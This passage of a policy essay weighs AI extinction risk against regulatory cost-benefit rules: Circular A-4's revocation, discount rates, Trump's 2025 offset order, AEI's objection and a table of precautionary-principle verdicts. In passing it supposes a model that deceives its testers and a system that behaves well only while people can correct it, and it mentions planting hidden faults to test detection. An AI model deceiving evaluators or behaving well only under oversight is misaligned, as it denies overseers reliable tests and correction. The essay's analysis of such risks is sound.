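Phillips-Robins wanted to add these ideas to Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance on how agencies should analyze regulations. OMB issued a new version in November 2023. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). OMB did so in February 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) confirms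 the return to the 2003 text, which came nineteen years before Phillips-Robins's proposal.

In his 2024 essay, Sunstein quoted advice from the 2003 version that he said had applied until 2023. The advice was that when uncertainty comes from a lack of data, an agency might consider deferring its decision until it has studied the problem further, but that delay has costs too. This advice now applies again. It allows an agency to wait before making a decision about AI, but it doesn't include a way to estimate the cost of waiting when nobody knows the probability of disaster.

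The return to the older version matters most for distant harms. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell says that the 2003 version recommends discount rates of 7% and 3%, while the 2023 version used 2% for effects up to 2079 and gradually lower rates after that. Suppose there is a 1% chance of extinction fifty years from now, and that it would cost $600 trillion. The expected loss is then $6 trillion.

| Discount rate | Present value of the expected loss |
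|---|---|
| 7% | About $200 billion |
| 3% | About $1.4 trillion |
| 2% | About $2.2 trillion |

An agency that used the 7% rate could justify less than a tenth of the spending it could justify at 2%. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thought its proposed rate of 1.7% was too low and suggested about 3%, with alternatives between 2% and 5%.

Under the 2003 version, agencies should also focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States and report effects elsewhere separately. If 300 million of the six billion people who would die are Americans, the main analysis would include only a twentieth of the deaths. At $6 million a life, those deaths would still be valued at $1.8 quadrillion, so leaving out foreign deaths would rarely change the result for a cheap safety test, though it could for an expensive delay.

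According to Cordes, the 2023 draft also seemed to encourage agencies to consider giving less weight to benefits for people with high incomes. This resembles Posner's idea of discounting extra consumption in rich countries. Cordes doubted that agencies should weight benefits by income, because it mixes the question of whether a rule is efficient with the question of who gains from it.

Trump's order of January 2025 adds a limit that none of the critics proposed. An agency that issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and savings from repealed rules must offset the new rule's costs, as far as the law permits. These requirements apply however large the new rule's benefits are, so even a rule that removed a real danger of extinction would need offsets. The order exempts national security regulations, which might include some rules on AI, and lets OMB grant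 waivers for emergencies.

### The American Enterprise Institute's objection

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, opposes general precautionary rules for generative AI. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that language models such as ChatGPT and Claude work differently from the older "big data" systems that governments had in mind when they wrote their rules. The paper's main example of such rules is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts applications by the risk officials expect from them. High-risk applications have to pass rigorous tests before they are sold, and their operators have to monitor them afterwards. AEI would prefer regulators to deal with applications case by case.

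Regulating each use of AI separately makes sense for harms specific to that use. A model that gives medical advice can go wrong in very different ways from one that screens job applicants, and a medical regulator is more likely to understand the medical failures. Separate regulation makes less sense for a danger that comes from the model itself. If a model could deceive its testers, every application built on it would have the same fault, and a regulator responsible for only one application might not be looking for it.

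The argument may also support the case for precautions. If language models are so different that officials can't sort their risks in advance, officials probably can't assign probabilities to those risks either. Sunstein treats that as a reason to consider precautions, while AEI treats it as a reason to avoid broad ones. Avoiding them is safe only if the first serious case leaves regulators time to respond.

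### Verdicts

The table shows whether the danger of extinction from advanced AI satisfies each wording. The answers are for a government considering cheap safety tests, unless the table mentions another measure.

| Wording | Verdict | Condition that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein 2005 | Depends on whether any evidence supports a probability | Knowledge |
| Sunstein 2006 | Satisfied | Severity: extinction passes the threshold, and the principle covers known and unknown probabilities |
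| Sunstein 2020 | Satisfied | Cost: the tests are cheap compared with the possible loss |
| Sunstein 2024 | Depends on whether a measure could remove the worst case without extreme losses | Cost |
| Posner | Depends on whether the probability is above the measure's breakeven point | Probability |
| Wiener | Satisfied, if the tests create no serious danger of their own | Cost, including new risks |
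| Graham | Depends on how reliably tests detect a dangerous system | Knowledge |
| Wildavsky | Depends on whether people could recover from the first serious failure | Irreversibility |
| Goklany | Depends on whether a measure would save more lives than it costs by delaying AI's benefits | Expected deaths on each side |
| Thierer 2016, all five conditions | Not satisfied | Probability: even 10% isn't high |
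| Thierer 2022, "or" read literally | Satisfied | Severity: one condition is enough |

AI fits Sunstein's 2024 wording less well than the unknown extinction risk in the test hazards did, because a $1 billion precaution removed that danger completely and no cheap measure does the same for AI. Safety tests leave extinction possible, so they don't improve the worst case. A ban might improve it, but would give up the gains that Sunstein calls extraordinary. His closing remark about strong protective measures is less strict than his three conditions and would allow the tests. Officials who preferred the conditions could still support the tests under his 2006 principle if they were willing to put at least a rough range on the probability.

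Researchers can already investigate what Graham's verdict depends on by hiding a known fault in a system and measuring how often a test finds it, though finding planted faults wouldn't prove that the test finds faults nobody has thought of. Wildavsky's verdict is much harder to settle in advance. Each failure that people recover from is some evidence that they can recover from the next one, but a system that behaved well only while people could correct it would produce the same record.
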